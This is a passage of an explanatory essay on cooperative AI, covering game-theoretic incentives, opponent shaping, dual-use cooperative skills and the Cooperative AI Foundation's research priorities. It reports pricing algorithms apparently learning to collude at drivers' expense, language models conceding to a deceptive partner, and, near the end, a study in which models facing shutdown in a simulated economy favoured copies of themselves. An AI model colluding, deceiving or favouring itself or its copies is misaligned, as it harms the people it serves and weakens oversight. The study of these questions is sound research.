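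Principals can also agree to give their agents objectives that differ from their own. Suppose the owners of two driverless cars in Chicken agree that if both cars go straight, a coin toss will decide which one swerves. Each owner would then average 1 instead of the 0 from a crash. But they program the cars to treat the toss as being as bad as a crash, so the cars choose exactly as they would have without the agreement, and neither owner can end up worse off. If each car goes straight half the time, both owners' averages rise from 0.75 to 1. Hammond and colleagues describe such guaranteed gains, which researchers call safe Pareto improvements. They are impossible in a zero-sum game, where no outcome is better for both owners than another.

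#### Repetition and institutions

In a repeated game, players can reward or punish each other in later rounds. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Defecting against tit-for-tat saves 0.5 now and loses $g$ one round later, so cooperating is better if $\gamma g > 0.5$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This requires $\gamma$ to be above 1/3 at $g = 1.5$ and above about 0.83 at $g = 0.6$. In the zero-sum version, $\gamma$ would have to be above 1, which means a later round would have to matter more than the present one.

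Institutions can extend this incentive to people who rarely meet the same partner twice. Dafoe and colleagues describe a good reputation as collateral that a player would lose by cheating. They also describe file-sharing networks whose members refuse to share with people who offer nothing in return. A network can later build this rule into its software by slowing those people's service. Such rules work because sharing benefits the recipient more than it burdens the sharer.

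An institution with its own money can do more, since it can pay players to cooperate without taking the payment from either of them. It could even pay the players of a zero-sum game to cooperate, but all their joint gain would be the institution's money. Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies a planning program that sees what learning programs do and then gives them extra rewards and penalties, which it chooses by predicting how each learner will change its strategy in response. In small games such as Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the learners began by cooperating 25% of the time and learned to cooperate when the planner was present. Without it, they learned to defect with high probability.

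Baumann then turned the planner off after 4,000 episodes of training. Cooperation lasted in some games and broke down in others, but even in games that needed continued intervention, the required payments shrank over time. In theory, this may be because the games have different equilibria. If mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium, the planner only has to get the players to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so each player gains by defecting once the payments stop.

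#### Shaping how an opponent learns

A player who expects the other to learn can influence what it learns without paying it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, describes opponent shaping as making decisions that guide opponents' learning towards better outcomes. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy $\theta_1$ to increase its payoff $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ against the other's current strategy $\theta_2$. One kind of shaper predicts the other's next adjustment and instead tries to increase

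$$V_1\!\left(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the other player's learning step.

Suppose a learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability $p$. The shaper always answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation a fraction $k$ of the time. The learner's long-run average is then

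$$(gk - 0.5)\,p$$

If $gk$ is above 0.5, the learner earns more by cooperating more often, so it learns to cooperate. In the zero-sum version, $k$ would have to be above 1, which is impossible. The table compares the requirements of these methods.

| | $g = 0.5$ (zero-sum) | $g = 0.6$ | $g = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side payments that help both | None | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Gain to each from a contract | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
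| Discount factor needed for tit-for-tat | Impossible | Above 0.83 | Above 0.33 |
| Share of cooperation a shaper must return | Impossible | Above 0.83 | Above 0.33 |

A tiny common interest makes cooperation possible but fragile. At $g = 0.6$, a shaper that failed to reciprocate one in five cooperative moves would teach the learner to defect.

These methods also need conditions that real agents may not meet. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that peer incentives and opponent shaping had worked only with relatively simple learners and environments, and had not yet transferred to agents based on language models. They also doubted methods that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm, because self-interested companies develop their agents separately.

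### Skills that help both sides of a conflict

A shaper can also use its influence to exploit the learner, which takes the same skill as bringing about mutual cooperation. At $g = 1.5$, if the shaper returns cooperation only 40% of the time, the learner still does best by always cooperating. The learner then averages a payoff of 0.1 and the shaper 1.3, compared with 1 each if the shaper always returned cooperation.

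Dafoe and colleagues warn that many cooperative abilities are dual-use, meaning that they can help others or harm them. Someone who understands another person's aims can propose a better deal or find a weakness. An agent that can make its messages believable can use that ability to tell the truth or to lie. Commitments make both promises and threats credible. Hammond and colleagues add that an agent can also protect itself by committing in advance not to give in to threats.

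The painting example shows that the effect of an ability can depend on the mix of buyers. Suppose the seller learns to tell how much each buyer values the painting. If buyers are equally likely to value it at 60 or 80, she now sells every time, which raises her average gain from 15 to 20 and leaves the buyers no worse off. But if only one buyer in five values it at 80, then without the ability she would ask everyone for 60, and the buyers who value it at 80 would each keep 20. With the ability, she charges those buyers 80, which raises her average gain by 4 and lowers the buyers' average gain by the same amount.

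Reading buyers' preferences creates gains in one market and only transfers money in the other. The seller reads buyers equally well in both, so no test of that ability could distinguish the two markets.

### Trying to favour cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a $15 million philanthropic commitment, has a policy of supporting "differential progress". It favours research on capabilities that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments over research on capabilities that are also useful for deception, manipulation or disempowering others. The policy does not require a capability to be harmless in every case. To apply the policy to the painting example, we would have to ask how often sellers face each kind of market and whether a transfer from buyers to sellers matters.

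The Cooperative AI Foundation treats how far differential development is possible as an open question. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes a high-priority grant area, it asks for theoretical and experimental work on this question and favours definitions and measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses. One of its grants, to Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University for 2025–2026, supports work on measures of AI systems' coercive abilities. According to the project description, some of these abilities are also essential for cooperation, including those that make commitments more credible.

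The Cooperative AI Foundation remains interested in these capabilities but cautious about them. In June 2026, it invited research on large groups of agents that serve different principals, including stress tests of systems for identity, reputation and commitment (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). According to its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), the Foundation's research director advised researchers to consider dual-use and backfire risks when choosing projects. At the same event, Marc Lanctot of Google DeepMind argued that multi-agent AI should move beyond models of perfectly rational, adversarial agents. He wants systems to model who they are dealing with, how those agents think and how their behaviour changes. Such modelling would help in mixed-motive settings, but it would also help a seller like the one above.

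Dafoe and colleagues suggest that some capabilities may favour cooperation. They give cheap talk as an example, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. But this option protects only listeners who recognise the harm. In the experiment where two assistants had to schedule a meeting, some language models often conceded to a deceptive partner instead of ignoring its claims. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest favouring contracts over commitments that one party can make alone. Nobody can impose a threat through a contract that the victim has to sign, unless another threat forces the victim to sign.

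A contract or an unspoken understanding can also harm people outside it. German petrol stations began to use adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and researchers later found that adoption had raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues, who report this finding, consider it strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. The sellers gained from this cooperation at drivers' expense. Hammond and colleagues expect better general capabilities to reduce failures among agents with the same goal, but warn that the same improvements could worsen both conflict and collusion.

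Dafoe and colleagues argue more broadly that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skill probably do more good than harm. They reason that cooperation benefits those who take part in it, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, just as neither of two chess players who train equally hard gains on the other. They also point to the growth of cooperation in biological and human history, from single cells to large states.

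The argument that advantages cancel out depends on both sides improving together. If only the seller learns to read preferences, nothing cancels her advantage. If threats destroy something when they fail, two equally skilled opponents can still both lose. Dafoe and colleagues recognise that their argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth, and they cite nuclear deterrence as a case where each side's destructive ability also restrained the other. That case is weak support, since a small yearly chance of nuclear war could be unacceptable even if none has happened so far. The historical pattern is also limited support, because cooperative groups often grew by competing with others and sometimes by destroying them.

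### Why an agent cooperates

The Foundation also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. If developers can't separate cooperative from exploitative abilities, they could try to build systems that tend to use them to cooperate. They would need to know why a system cooperates, because one that cooperates only when it benefits from doing so may stop when interests conflict.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, note that research on AI cooperation has mostly asked how to design systems and institutions that encourage it. They ask instead how to infer motives from cooperative behaviour. This raises an identifiability problem like the one in inverse game theory, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model might help a copy of itself because it values the copy's success, because the copy shares its goals,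 or because it expects a favour in return. If the copy's rewards became opposed to the model's, a model that valued the copy's success should keep helping, while one that cared only about shared goals should stop.

Perrault and Wilder tested three language models in a simulated economy. Each model had to earn credits to cover its running costs and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between packages that gave different tasks or credits to itself and another model. In one condition, future partners would see its choices. This gives a self-interested model a reason to build a reputation, but they assume it does not change how much the model cares about the other one.

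GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 were more generous with credits and preferred tasks when their choices were public, which suggests that their cooperation was partly strategic. Claude Fable 5.1 generally valued the other model's credits as much as its own, whether or not its choices were public. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Fable mostly wasn't cooperating as a means to some other end. But when they told the models that success was the average number of credits a model earned over many simulations, Sol and GLM became much less cooperative, and Fable began to favour copies of itself.

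Small changes in wording also affected the results. Sol often accepted its own shutdown if another model would receive 10,000 credits and was described as its "continuation", but almost never did when an otherwise identical description called that model a "fork". Perrault and Wilder therefore warn that these results may not predict behaviour in other settings. They expect such tests to become more informative as developers build models with more stable dispositions.
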